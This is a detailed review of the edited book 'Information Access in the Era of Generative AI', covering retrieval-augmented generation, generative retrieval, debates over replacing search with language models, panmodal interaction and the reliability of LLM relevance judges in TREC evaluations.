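# "Information Access in the Era of Generative AI", edited by Ryen W. White and Chirag Shah

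## What the book is and the search technology it covers

*Information Access in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) is an academic book in nine chapters about how generative AI, software that produces new text or images on request, changes how people find and use information. Ryen W. White and Chirag Shah edited the book and wrote its introduction, and other researchers wrote the remaining eight chapters. The book belongs to information retrieval (IR), the research field behind search engines, which studies how to find items in a large collection that meet a person's need. For most of the field's history, search engines only had to find items that already existed. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, can also write an answer. The editors use the term generative information retrieval (GenIR) for information access that uses generative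 AI, whether to find documents or to write the answer.

The book is number 51 in Springer's *Information Retrieval Series* and has ix + 248 pages. Its copyright year is 2025, though a retailer lists the e-book's release date as 24 December 2024. Springer aims it at graduate students and researchers and says most parts need no background in information retrieval or AI. The chapters date from 2024, so their claims about what language models can do apply to the systems of that year.

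When the book came out, White was a research scientist and deputy lab director at Microsoft Research. Microsoft runs Bing, a search engine that the book discusses and that uses technology from his team's research. Shah was a professor in the Information School at the University of Washington, where he worked on building and auditing information systems.

The book seems to have grown out of a workshop that White and Shah ran on Microsoft's campus in Redmond on 28 and 29 September 2023. They had planned to hold it in 2020, on search systems that support a person's whole task and not just single queries, but the pandemic prevented it. By the time they revived the plan, generative AI had disrupted much of the field. Nearly 50 people came, two thirds of them students. In their *Report on the 1st Workshop on Task Focused IR* (2023), Shah and White mentioned a journal issue or an edited book as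 possible follow-ups. They named no particular volume, but this one appeared a year later, and Jacek Gwizdka, a panellist at the workshop, co-wrote its third chapter.

The participants saw uses for generative AI at nearly every stage of a search, from working out what a user means to summarising results and linking answers to their sources. They listed more reservations than uses. They would not use it for questions that need precise or reproducible answers, or in domains such as health and law, where a wrong answer could do serious harm. They also worried about users who know too little about a subject to notice a bad answer. They generally wanted AI to augment people's judgment, not replace it. These views come from group discussions, not tests of any system, so they are best read as a record of opinion in late 2023. Health came up several times over the two days, and a health question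 also shows the differences between the competing designs quite well.

### One health question, three designs

Suppose someone types "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?"

A traditional search engine answers a question with a ranked list of links. It builds an index in advance that records which pages contain each word. It then looks up the words of the question, scores the matching pages for likely relevance and shows the best ones first. The engine may rank a poor page above a good one, the top page may be wrong or years out of date, and the reader may miss a sentence that matters to them, such as one about people with kidney disease. However, Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024), in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, point out that searchers form an impression of each source from its title, summary and address before opening anything. A list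 also gives some protection against misunderstanding. "Blood pressure tablets" covers many different drugs, and an engine can list pages about several of them, whereas a system that writes its reply usually gives one answer to one reading of the question.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. In the simplest version, which Ai, Zhan and Liu (2025) call "naive RAG" in *Foundations of GenIR*, the search engine fetches pages, the software pastes them into the model's prompt (its input text) with the question, and the model writes a reply. Many such systems cite the pages with links.

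Retrieval errors carry over into this design, since a bad page in the prompt can lead to a bad sentence in the answer. The writing step also adds its own errors. Ai and colleagues cite studies in which models favoured passages according to their position in the prompt, handled long documents poorly and lost accuracy when irrelevant results were mixed in. A model may also answer from its training and make little use of the retrieved pages. The system could therefore find a page that warns people with kidney disease against the combination and still omit the warning from its answer.

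More elaborate versions of RAG let the system decide when to search, what to search for and where. The best time to search is just before the model makes a mistake, but that is hard to spot without already knowing the right answer. Some systems search at fixed intervals, such as once per sentence, and others search when the model's probabilities show that it is uncertain. The choice of search terms also matters. Ai and colleagues describe an experiment by Su and others, who built queries from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others. This raised performance by nearly 20% on several benchmarks without changing the retrieval system.

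Readers of a RAG answer can open its citations, but it is doubtful how much this protects them. Aliannejadi and colleagues observe that developers have no clear way to make a model base its sentences on the page it cites, and that readers cannot tell which parts of the answer came from that page and which from training. A careful reader has to open the page and look for the supporting sentence, which is the work the answer was supposed to save. Aliannejadi and colleagues suggest that a system might instead tell the user how many sources it found and what the more trustworthy ones contain.

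A language model can also answer from its training alone. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far, and selects one. It doesn't consult any documents while doing this. The answer about ibuprofen may well be right. Ai and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT already matched web search engines for accuracy on short factual questions, and that users were happier with it. But the answer may also be a hallucination (generated content that is false or unsupported by the sources given), or it may be out of date if a regulator changed its advice after the model's training ended. The reader sees no sources and can check the answer only by starting a separate search.

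Ai and colleagues consider hallucination impossible to rule out in theory, because a model that produces text by sampling from probabilities can always produce something that was not in its training data. They add that creativity has the same origin. Their argument gives no rate of hallucination, which depends on the model and the question, and developers have long since replaced the models of 2024.

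They organise their whole chapter around the distinction between the last two designs. They call it "information generation" when the content comes from the model's own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and "information synthesis" when the model combines content from outside sources. They prefer synthesis for work that demands precision, partly because developers can inspect and replace the documents, which they cannot do with knowledge stored in parameters. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a system that determines when to search can switch between the two within a single reply.

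### Generative document retrieval

Language models can also take over the job of the index and leave the documents as they are. In generative document retrieval, one trained model outputs the identifiers of relevant documents, with no separate index. The ibuprofen question goes in, a short code comes out, and the system fetches the page that carries the code. The user still reads a page that somebody wrote. The model can pick the wrong page, but it does not compose the medical advice. (Researchers often call this simply "generative retrieval", and some use "GenIR" for it as well, a narrower sense than the book's.)

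The idea goes back to Metzler and others, who proposed a "differentiable index", a neural network trained on the whole collection until its parameters can serve as the index. Supporters expect this to save storage and to merge the several stages of a search engine into one model that developers can train directly for the final result. Retrieval quality depends heavily on how the document identifiers are built. Some systems build them from real words or from a document's place in a tree of topics. People can read these identifiers, but a few words capture little of a long document, so retrieval usually suffers. Other systems build identifiers from learned vectors, lists of numbers that preserve more of the meaning.

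When generative retrieval uses vectors to identify documents, however, it closely resembles dense retrieval, an existing method that turns every document and query into a vector and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest the query's. Ai and colleagues cite a proof by Wu and others that generative retrieval with vector-based identifiers is equivalent to dense retrieval with several vectors per document. If so, the two methods have the same theoretical limit on accuracy, and the newer one needs some other advantage. Ai and colleagues argue that speed is unlikely to be that advantage, because running a large model usually takes longer than searching a database of vectors. Generative retrieval is also harder to maintain. When a health agency withdraws a page, the operator of an ordinary index can delete its entry, but nobody knows which parameters of a neural network to change to remove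 the page. Ai and colleagues call the value of the approach "controversial" and guess that its future may lie in explainability.

Later work has not settled the matter in favour of generative retrieval. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGR*, found that it still struggled with search tasks it had not been trained on, and Dong, Tang and de Rijke (2026), in *Multi-Step Semantic Reasoning in Generative Retrieval*, report that it has trouble with complex numerical questions about financial reports. Both teams were proposing their own fixes, which gave them some reason to stress the problems, though they also want the method to work.

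### What the chapters cover

White and Shah make their case for AI-assisted search in the introduction. Chapter 2 (*Foundations of GenIR*) then explains the engineering described above and how developers build and train language models. It includes the scaling law that guided much of the industry's spending: L(x) = L∞ + k·x^(−α). Here L is the model's prediction error, x is the size of the model or of its training data, L∞ is a floor below which the error does not fall, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. As x grows, the error keeps falling, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Ai and colleagues leave open whether a smaller prediction error brings a proportionate gain on tasks people care about, and they note that a big model costs more every time someone uses it.

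The same chapter's discussion of future systems is its most dated part. In 2024 it described a request such as "write a survey on RAG" as beyond the search systems of the time, because a person had to split it into separate queries and assemble the results. AI agents, systems that carry out steps of a task for a user, now take on such work.

Chapter 3, by Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani, is about the interaction between the user and the system. It starts from Robert Taylor's 1960s scheme of four levels of information need. The person with the tablets might begin with a vague unease (the visceral need), then realise that it has to do with mixing medicines (conscious), then put it as a full question (formalised), and finally type "ibuprofen blood pressure" because that is the kind of query search boxes seem designed for (compromised). Traditional engines serve the formalised and compromised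 levels. The authors believe that conversation could help with all four, though they call their list of ways to do this speculative.

In the studies that Aliannejadi and colleagues review, language models could write a sensible clarifying question when told to, but were poor at judging when one was needed. In a controlled experiment by Zou and others, one poor question made people less likely to engage with better ones later in the session.

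User feedback also becomes harder to interpret. Commercial search engines improved largely by recording clicks, skipped results and time spent on pages. Someone who gets a written answer often just leaves, and the logs look the same whether they were satisfied or gave up. Researchers had done little work on interface design. Of roughly 750 preprints on language models in information retrieval between 2020 and 2024, only 22 mentioned a user interface in the abstract.

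Trippas, Spina and Scholer wrote chapter 4, on adapting these systems to users, tasks and scenarios. In chapter 5, *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback*, Ai, Dou and Zhang (2025) return to feedback from the developer's side. Their definition of "user" includes AI agents and other software that send requests to a search system, so feedback no longer comes only from people. Much of the chapter is about alignment, which is further training to make a model's output match what people want. In the best-known method, people compare several answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model to predict those preferences and adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

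Ai, Dou and Zhang identify two aims that matter especially for information access. One is personalisation, which depends on a user's location, circumstances and history as well as their preferred tone. This aim is slightly at odds with the 2023 workshop's warning against using generative AI to tailor search behaviour or quietly influence particular groups. The other is telling similar documents apart. When researchers asked an off-the-shelf model to summarise several documents that differed only in detail, it tended to write the same summary for each. Each summary might be acceptable alone, but identical summaries are nearly useless in a list of search results. A person choosing between two ibuprofen leaflets, one for adults and one for children, could not tell which to open. One remedy is to score the model on a group of related documents together, which rewards it for bringing out the differences.

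Chapter 6, *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Alaofi, Arabzadeh, Clarke and Sanderson, 2024), covers how to test such systems and the use of language models for testing. Chapter 7, *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2025), discusses the risks to society. Chapter 8, by Wang, Zhang and Chua, is about recommendation, and the last chapter, by Murdock, Lee and Hersh, is about designing for the future of information access.

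## The editors' case for AI-assisted search, and the views it competes with

White and Shah wrote their introduction during a debate about whether language models should replace search engines. The debate goes back to *Rethinking Search*, a proposal by four Google researchers (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021). The researchers argue that someone with a question would often rather ask an expert, but a search engine only points to documents that may contain the answer, and the reader has to open and compare them. They see ranking as a symptom of offering people a selection of possible answers.

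Language models could already write answers in 2021, but Metzler and colleagues called them "dilettantes". A model might learn that the sky is blue without learning which documents say so, so it could not cite sources for its statements. They proposed a "corpus model", a single network that learns how words relate to each other and to documents, and how documents relate to each other. Training this model would replace building an index, and running it would replace retrieving and scoring documents. The same model could turn a query into document identifiers, a question into an answer, or a document's identifier into a summary.

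The document identifiers led to generative document retrieval, which has had mixed results. The larger goal was to produce written answers. For the question "What are the health benefits and risks of red wine?", a health search engine returns a list of pages, while a language model in 2021 returned a fluent paragraph with no indication of its sources. Metzler and colleagues wanted a paragraph that sets out the evidence on both sides and cites it, as a good Wikipedia article does. They defined an expert system by the quality of its answers, regardless of whether it has any understanding.

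They acknowledged that models hallucinate, and that nobody knew how to add new documents without damaging what a model had already learned, or how to make it forget a deleted one. They also acknowledged that a model that writes first and attaches references afterwards may cite pages that don't match its text. They called the article a research proposal, not a plan for any Google product. Google and Bing have since put generated answers on their results pages, as the article proposed, but they have not replaced the index. They still retrieve pages first and write the answers from those.

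### What a single answer leaves out

Shah and the linguist Emily M. Bender replied in detail in *Situating Search* (2022), which also covered two language systems that Google announced in 2021. Shah and Bender raised a technical objection and a conceptual one.

The technical objection is that a language model learns only from the form of text, which carries no signal about meaning. Shah and Bender concluded that such a model cannot reason about arithmetic or dates, and that when it answers such a question correctly, it has only happened to assemble suitable strings. They called the expectation that it will reason a "category error". In the book's seventh chapter, Mitra and colleagues credit them with the wider claim that presenting language models as search engines may itself be a category error, but in 2022 Shah and Bender used the phrase only about reasoning. Their objection has become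 much less convincing, because chance does not explain how language models now solve research-level problems in mathematics.

Bender and Shah gave more weight to the conceptual objection, which does not depend on how capable the models are. Bender told MIT Technology Review (2022) that "there is something wrong with the vision" and called it infantilizing to assume that people get information by having an expert hand it to them. Shah complained that researchers had asked what they could do rather than what they should do.

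People search in many ways, and Shah and Bender use a scheme by Nicholas Belkin and others to show how many. It describes a search by four choices:

- the person knows what they want, or is scanning a list
- they are selecting an item, or learning about a subject
- they can specify the thing, or will only recognise it when they see it
- they want the information itself, or information about it, such as who published it.

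Combining four two-way choices gives 16 search strategies, and people move between them during a single task. An answering system suits simple lookups better than it suits the other strategies.

One of their examples is someone who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The web has relevant pages from governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A list of results shows this range, so the reader can learn what kinds of help exist. A single answer may blend several sources and cite only one. Another example is a person in the United States who wants a 24-hour nurse advice line and does not know that each line serves only certain hospitals or insurance plans. A librarian would ask about insurance, and a list of links would at least show the providers' names, but a model would probably just give a number. The University of Washington's *Preserving context and user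 intent in the future of web search* (2022) describes something similar happening to a friend of Bender's, who waited through a long hold to reach a nurse who could not help.

The nurse example is the weaker of the two, since a chat system can also ask about insurance, although the models of 2024 were bad at judging when to ask. The eviction example is harder to rebut, but it counts against giving one blended answer more than against language models. An answer can lose its context even when no text is generated. In October 2021, for example, Google displayed a university's list of things not to do after a seizure and left out the words "Do not".

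That case comes from the follow-up, Shah and Bender (2024), in *Envisioning Information Access Systems*, where they ask whether language models belong in information access at all. They set four conditions for a use that is both beneficial and safe:

- only the form of the language matters, not its content
- fluent text would not mislead anyone
- people could identify and filter out bias and hateful content
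- the developers built the model without data theft, exploitative labour or profligate use of energy and water.

The first condition rules out nearly all information access, because people look for information for the sake of its content. Shah and Bender still see some promise in two uses. One is writing computer code, which a programmer can run to check. The other is finding a name on the tip of one's tongue, which an ordinary search can confirm. Both are quick and easy to check, and ease of checking seems a more practical test than the first condition. They worry less about models that work behind the scenes, for example to classify text or add alternative wordings to a query.

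Their review also includes evidence for the other side. In an experiment by Bickmore and others with 89 adults, a third of the participants with low health literacy found a suitable clinical trial with help from a conversational agent, while none did with the search engine alone. The 2016 agent was nothing like today's models, but it helped the kind of user Shah and Bender worry about.

### White and Shah's case for assistance

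White came to the subject through complex search tasks, which take many steps and draw on many sources. White's *Navigating Complex Search Tasks with AI Copilots* (2023), based on a conference keynote, is about how assistants built on generative AI could help with these tasks. A 2024 article, "Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents", appears to be a later version, with the term "agents" replacing "copilots". In it White called natural language "an expressive and powerful means of communicating intentions and preferences", which *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) quotes.

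In the introduction to *Information Access in the Era of Generative AI*, White and Shah say that AI should "augment, amplify, and empower people, not replace them". They point out that the results from search engines depend heavily on how well a person words the query. Conversation and generated answers could help people who search badly and anyone whose task has many parts.

White and Shah expect AI agents to move from finding information to using it, for example by making reservations. Several agents may work together, as in AutoGen, a system White helped create. They also expect assistants to have "near-infinite memory" of their users and to offer help unasked, prompted by an incoming email or a change of location. Small models may do much of this on phones and laptops, to protect privacy and save energy, and pass harder requests to large models in the cloud.

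Agents of this kind soon became products, such as Anthropic's Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator, which operate software to complete a user's task. White and Shah were therefore right that agents would act as well as inform, but they were vaguer about control. They promise users full visibility and control when agents work together, then make oversight of an agent's actions optional in the next sentence. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a trip has given general consent without approving each purchase.

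White and Shah concede that AI-assisted search has many problems. They mention the Google answer that recommended eating a rock a day, and they worry that people will rely on AI too much and lose the ability to step in. Generated answers also remove chance discoveries and the learning that comes from rewording a query and judging the results. Bias remains, existing evaluation methods don't suit these systems well, and websites may lose the visits that pay for their content. They suggest remedies including ethical guidelines, links to sources, user education, and agents that give hints instead of finished work. They offer no evidence that these would be enough, so their case depends heavily on developers acting responsibly.

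Others in the field were setting out plans at the same time. *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (Price, 2024) announced a report of the same name from the Computing Community Consortium, part of the American Computing Research Association. Hamed Zamani, one of the report's four authors, also co-wrote the book's third chapter. According to the report, generative AI changes search, and retrieval can in turn make generative AI more efficient and trustworthy. Shah and Bender are warier of combining the two. They insist that information retrieval is not a subfield of AI and should judge AI by whether it meets people's needs. White and Shah cite them in calling for the field to reassess its research focus.

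### Panmodal interaction

The introduction's most distinctive idea is panmodal interaction, which comes from *Panmodal Information Interaction* (Shah and White, 2024). They use "modality" to mean a way of interacting with an information system, such as typing queries, chatting or receiving unprompted suggestions. Panmodal interaction means using several modalities, separately or together, and it has three forms.

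One person in their survey described using a search engine to find examples of good reports and a chat system to draft a new one. Suppose the report is about replacing an office's gas boiler.

- **Multimodal:** search and chat are both available, perhaps on the same page. The writer decides which to use and copies material from one to the other.
- **Crossmodal:** the system helps with the switch. When the writer asks the chat system for current boiler prices, it suggests a web search and passes on the details of the building.
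- **Transmodal:** the system treats the report as one task. It finds model reports, drafts an outline, searches for prices and draws a chart of the costs, and it keeps track of what remains to be done.

In 2024, Shah and White found many multimodal products but very little crossmodal support. People who wanted transmodal support had to improvise it.

For the survey, they recruited a few hundred online crowdworkers who had recently used both search and chat. Removing bots and poor answers left 130 responses, all from English speakers in the United States. The respondents described their own experiences and chose the most suitable modality for each of six given tasks.

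| Task | Search | Chat | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a vacation | 61% | 28% | 6% | 5% |
| Finding out about an upcoming event | 58% | 11% | 29% | 2% |
| Learning a new skill | 31% | 23% | 41% | 5% |
| Diagnosing medical symptoms | 28% | 30% | 30% | 12% |
| Explaining photosynthesis | 17% | 55% | 24% | 5% |
| Writing a work report | 15% | 60% | 20% | 5% |

People chose search for plans and current facts, and chat for explanations and drafts. Shah and White write that people also preferred chat for learning a skill, but their figures don't support this, because only 23% chose chat alone, fewer than chose search, and the most common answer was both. People were split almost evenly on which to use for medical symptoms.

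Respondents who began a task with search were about as likely to switch to chat as to stay with search, while those who began with chat switched much less often. Shah and White's explanation is that chat answers are direct and requests are easy to revise. People may also stop looking once they have a plausible answer, as Shah and Bender feared, and the survey results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

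The sample is small, and because everyone in it already used chat, we can't use it to estimate how common chat was among the public. The answers are also self-reported, and nobody checked whether people did better with the modality they preferred. Still, the survey is relevant to one of Shah and Bender's complaints from 2022, that Google had offered no evidence that anyone wanted expert-style answers. By 2024, some people clearly wanted them for some tasks. Most of the same people still wanted a search engine to plan a vacation, so the results don't support replacing search.

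### Whether Shah's two positions are consistent

Shah co-wrote the case for assistance and both articles against building search around language models. The two positions fit together well on the design of search systems. In 2022 Shah and Bender asked for either a set of tools with clear hand-offs between them or one system that supports different kinds of search and the transitions between them. Panmodal interaction is very close to what they asked for. Shah and Bender also accepted that a dialogue agent could help someone look for a known item. White and Shah cite the 2022 article when discussing the loss of human control.

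Other differences are harder to reconcile. White and Shah praise generative AI's "ability to understand and generate human-like text", while Shah and Bender, in a 2024 article, deny that these systems understand the text they manipulate. Shah co-wrote both texts in the same year. Shah and Bender also want search to be free of commercial pressure and ask how it might become a public good, whereas White and Shah expect an assistant's knowledge of its user to be a selling point that keeps the user loyal.

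The main disagreement is about the burden of proof. Shah and Bender treat generative AI as one candidate among several and require evidence that it suits the task. They ask whether even a useful tool for finding half-remembered names would justify the environmental and social harm. White and Shah assume the technology will spread and look for ways to limit the damage. They mention energy use and the interests of publishers, but not the poorly paid workers who label disturbing material to make the models safer. A person can reasonably doubt that a technology should be deployed and still try to improve it once it has been. But someone who read only the introduction would not learn how serious Shah's doubts were.

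Shah's statements fall somewhere in between. Shah's 2023 keynote, *Generative AI and the Future of Information Access*, was meant to "cut through both hype and fear". In *AI and the Future of Information Access*, Shah describes some of the changes as welcome and others as harmful, and calls for tough questions about how complete and current a model's knowledge is.

Shah has continued to work on both sides of the question. In 2025 he and White published "Agents Are Not Enough", which reviews the long history of software agents and proposes a new ecosystem around them. According to *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, Shah and Lynda Tamine rejected "human-AI collaboration" as a metaphor the same year because it obscures questions of agency, accountability and labour. White and Shah had themselves written of "effective collaboration between humans and AI agents"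 in the introduction. At a conference in March 2026 Shah presented AI as a scaffold for learning, an idea already in the introduction. When a correspondent suggested beforehand that AI is just a tool, Shah agreed that this correctly described what AI is, but said it "may understate the practical stakes".

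## Whether language models can judge search results

The most contested question in chapter 6, *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation*, is whether a language model can replace people in testing search systems.

### Test collections, pooling and TREC

The standard tool for evaluating search engines is a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of search topics, and relevance judgments. These judgments are labels that record whether, or how well, a document meets the need behind a topic. A topic describes the need more fully than a query does. For the query "ibuprofen blood pressure", the topic might specify that the person takes tablets for high blood pressure and does not want general pages about painkillers. Once a collection exists, researchers can run any new search engine on it and score the results automatically.

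The method comes from Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield experiments in the 1960s, when a team could still check every document by hand. With millions of documents, this is impossible, so organisers use pooling. Several systems search for the same topic, the organisers merge the top results from each, and people judge only the documents in this pool. Everything else counts as irrelevant, so a new system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that the earlier systems missed.

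Few research groups can afford to do this alone. The best-known shared contest is the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1991. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) writes that judging a typical TREC track, a contest on one kind of search, takes about six contractors two to four weeks.

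Alaofi and colleagues list the simplifying assumptions that keep the cost down. They take most of them from Ellen Voorhees and add the last one themselves:

- A document is relevant if it is on the right topic. All relevant documents are therefore equally good, the relevance of one does not depend on the others, and the person's need stays the same.
- One set of judgments can stand for everyone who has the need.
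- The judges have found practically all the relevant documents.
- A single query represents each need.

None of these is quite true. For instance, a doctor and a patient want different pages about ibuprofen. The method works anyway, largely because replacing one set of judges with another hardly changes how the systems rank, even though people often disagree about individual documents, as Voorhees found in 1998. Agreement between two rankings is usually measured with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. The rankings from Voorhees's human judges reached 0.94.

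### The chapter's case for LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that judges relevance in place of a person. It receives a query, a document and a definition of each grade, and returns a grade. Alaofi and colleagues compare the likely fall in the price of relevance judgments to the fall in the price of aluminium, which was as precious as silver in 1884 and later became cheap enough for drink cans.

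*Information Access in the Era of Generative AI* predicts that cheap judgments will make much deeper pools of judged documents possible, and perhaps complete ones. Researchers could also define relevance more narrowly, for example by asking whether a lay reader would understand the page. This would help because many systems in a 2021 TREC track already filled their top ten places with relevant documents, which made the systems hard to distinguish. Because a model does not tire, it should also label the same document the same way each time if its settings are fixed.

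Language models could write more varied queries too. Researchers have found that people word a single information need in more than fifty ways, and that the choice of wording affects results more than the choice of ranking model. Alaofi and colleagues acknowledge that models can reproduce this variety only to a limited extent.

Some of these hopes were too high. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) used an LLM judge but still could not label all of its roughly 129,000 documents for each of 150 queries, which would have taken more than 19 million labels. The chapter also speculates that cheap judgments could be "the final nail in the coffin" for shared contests, but TREC's track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) was still running two years later, as *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) shows.

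### The Bing result

The main evidence that the labels are accurate comes from *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023), by Thomas, Spielman and two colleagues at Microsoft. The chapter says that GPT-4's labels were as accurate as those of crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks. In the paper's own figures, GPT-4's labels were more accurate than the crowd workers', but their accuracy depended heavily on the prompt.

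In their first experiment, Thomas and colleagues had GPT-4 label 3,000 query-document pairs from a 2004 TREC collection, using 32 different prompts, and compared its labels with those of TREC's trained assessors. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect.

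GPT-4's kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Earlier studies had found 0.24 to 0.52 for crowd workers on the same collection, and 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors on another collection. Asking for separate scores for topic and trustworthiness before the overall grade was the most useful change to the prompt. Thomas and colleagues then reworded their best prompt in 42 ways. Kappa varied from 0.50 to 0.72, and they could not see why some wordings did better. So an LLM judge that is consistent for one prompt may still give noticeably different labels when that prompt is paraphrased.

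The second comparison used Bing's own data. The ground truth was which result the searcher had preferred in each of about 2.5 million pairs.

| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

This is strong evidence because the people who made the searches knew what they wanted, but it comes from a closely supervised system. Thomas and colleagues chose the prompt by how well its labels agreed with the searchers' own, and trained assessors relabelled a sample of the model's work every week. The data are private, and the researchers were assessing their own company's product. They warned that an LLM judge might favour search systems that also use LLMs, but in 2023 they saw no sign that over-fitting to the model was a problem.

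### Testing generated answers

A RAG system may generate a new answer, so nobody can label the possible answers in advance. Alaofi and colleagues suggest testing such a system both end to end and at the retrieval step.

An end-to-end test measures the quality of the whole response, regardless of how the system works. One way to score the response is to check it for nuggets, the separate facts that a good answer should contain. For the ibuprofen question, these might include that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and that people with kidney disease face extra risk. Rajput and others proposed a nugget method in 2011, but trained people had to pick out the facts, and software could match them only by wording. A language model can do both jobs cheaply.

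However, nuggets measure only whether an answer includes the expected facts, and an answer can include them all and still make a false claim. The chapter therefore argues that fact-checking should become a standard part of evaluation. Its example is an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the correct policy, so a test of retrieval alone would have missed the error. A Canadian tribunal upheld the customer's claim against the airline.

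Testing retrieval separately still helps researchers find where a failure began. They can score the retrieved list as if it came from an ordinary search engine, but the usual measures were designed for human readers. For example, nDCG@10 adds up gᵢ / log₂(i + 1) over the first ten results, where gᵢ is the relevance grade of the result in position i, and divides the total by the best total possible. Lower results count for less because people lose patience. A language model can read much further down the list, so Alaofi and colleagues suggest that recall, the share of all relevant documents retrieved, may be a better measure.

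*A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2024), by two of the chapter's contributors, compares five ways for a model to grade answers. Arabzadeh and Clarke wanted a method that needs no human input but that a person can easily audit. Yes-or-no labels and counts of the subtopics covered meet both conditions. Graded labels are harder to audit because people have to agree on what each grade means. The other two methods compare the answer with an example of a good one, which somebody has to supply. The paper leaves factual accuracy to a separate check, so none of the five methods is designed to catch an error like Air Canada's.

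### The circularity objection

If a language model judges relevance well, a developer can use it as the search engine. The engine would rank the documents the model rates most relevant first and get a perfect score from that model, regardless of what people thought of the results. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), by Faggioli, Clarke and others, discusses the case for and against LLM judges. Its main concern is that "LLMs are not people".

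The chapter gives two replies. First, the judge is a form of "slow search". A production search engine has to respond within a few hundred milliseconds, while a judge can take as long as it needs, so it can perform better than the search engine and be used to evaluate it. Second, human judgments must still anchor the result, even if people end up monitoring models instead of labelling every document.

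In an invented example, search systems A and B each return five documents, with none in common. A's developers trained it on labels from the same language model that judges the results, so A tends to return pages that the model wrongly accepts as relevant.

| System | People accept | LLM judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 4 of 5 | the same 4 of 5 |

The judge and the people agree on eight of the ten labels. People accept 70% of the documents and the judge accepts 90%, so chance would produce agreement of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.41. This is within the range for crowd workers on the 2004 collection, even though the judge prefers A and people prefer B.

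If the judge had instead made one of its two mistakes on each system, kappa would be the same, but B would still win, by five documents to four. The ranking depends on how much the judge inflates each system's score relative to human judgments. In the original example, it inflates A's score by 0.4 and B's by nothing. The ranking reverses because this difference is larger than B's real lead of 0.2.

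Slow search does not solve this problem by itself, because extra time helps only if it removes the errors that A has learned to exploit. Human checks can solve it, depending on what people check. An audit that reported 80% agreement overall might well approve the judge, but one that counted errors separately for each system would find that both errors involved A.

### What later studies found

The best evidence for LLM judges comes from TREC's 2024 RAG track. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) used 77 sets of search results from 19 teams to compare NIST's human judgments with labels from GPT-4o. They produced the labels with the open-source copy of Bing's method described in *UMBRELA* (2024). On the 27 topics that people had judged in full, the system rankings based on human judgments and on GPT-4o's labels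 had a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Having people correct the model's labels, or judge only the passages it had not rejected, brought no clear benefit. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the model could replace human judges for ranking systems.

The model was much more lenient than the assessors. From an average pool of 332 passages per topic, people rejected 172 and the model rejected 108. This barely changed the overall ranking of systems, presumably because it raised most systems' scores by similar amounts. Agreement was weaker on single topics, with an average tau of 0.55. The study had no second set of human judgments, so we don't know whether two groups of people would have had a higher overall agreement than 0.89.

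Clarke and Dietz (2024) rejected the conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They found that tau fell to 0.51 among the top 20 systems, so the model and the people ordered about a quarter of the pairs of systems differently. This is a serious weakness, since researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. But closely matched systems are hard for anyone to rank, and Clarke and Dietz accept that some of the disagreement may be noise because there were so few topics.

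Noise is a less likely explanation for Clarke and Dietz's other results. One team, WaterlooClarke, had used GPT-4o to choose its search results in an attempt to exploit the automatic judge. Its entry ranked 5th by the model's labels and 28th by people's. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team re-sorting its results using the judge's own labels. Agreement between the model's and people's rankings, measured by tau, fell from about 0.84 to 0.63 for the top 60 systems and was −0.40 for the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the judge but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people.

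The simulation is an extreme case, because the teams would be using the same labels that are used to score them. It also partly supports the slow-search reply, since the re-sorting generally improved the systems' scores with human judges too. The language-model judge ranked results well, so developers had a reason to build it into their systems, but once they did, it could no longer measure those systems fairly.

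Soboroff, also a co-author of the TREC study, objects more generally that whoever writes the labels sets a ceiling, because no system can score higher than the answer key. A search engine that is better than the judge loses marks wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. Labels from an old model may therefore make a better new model look worse. Soboroff acknowledges that human labels also impose a ceiling, but regards human performance as the proper goal. The Bing result complicates this view, because GPT-4 predicted searchers' preferences better than hired judges did. Even with a ceiling, a better system can lose a few marks and still rank first, unless its rival shares the judge's errors.

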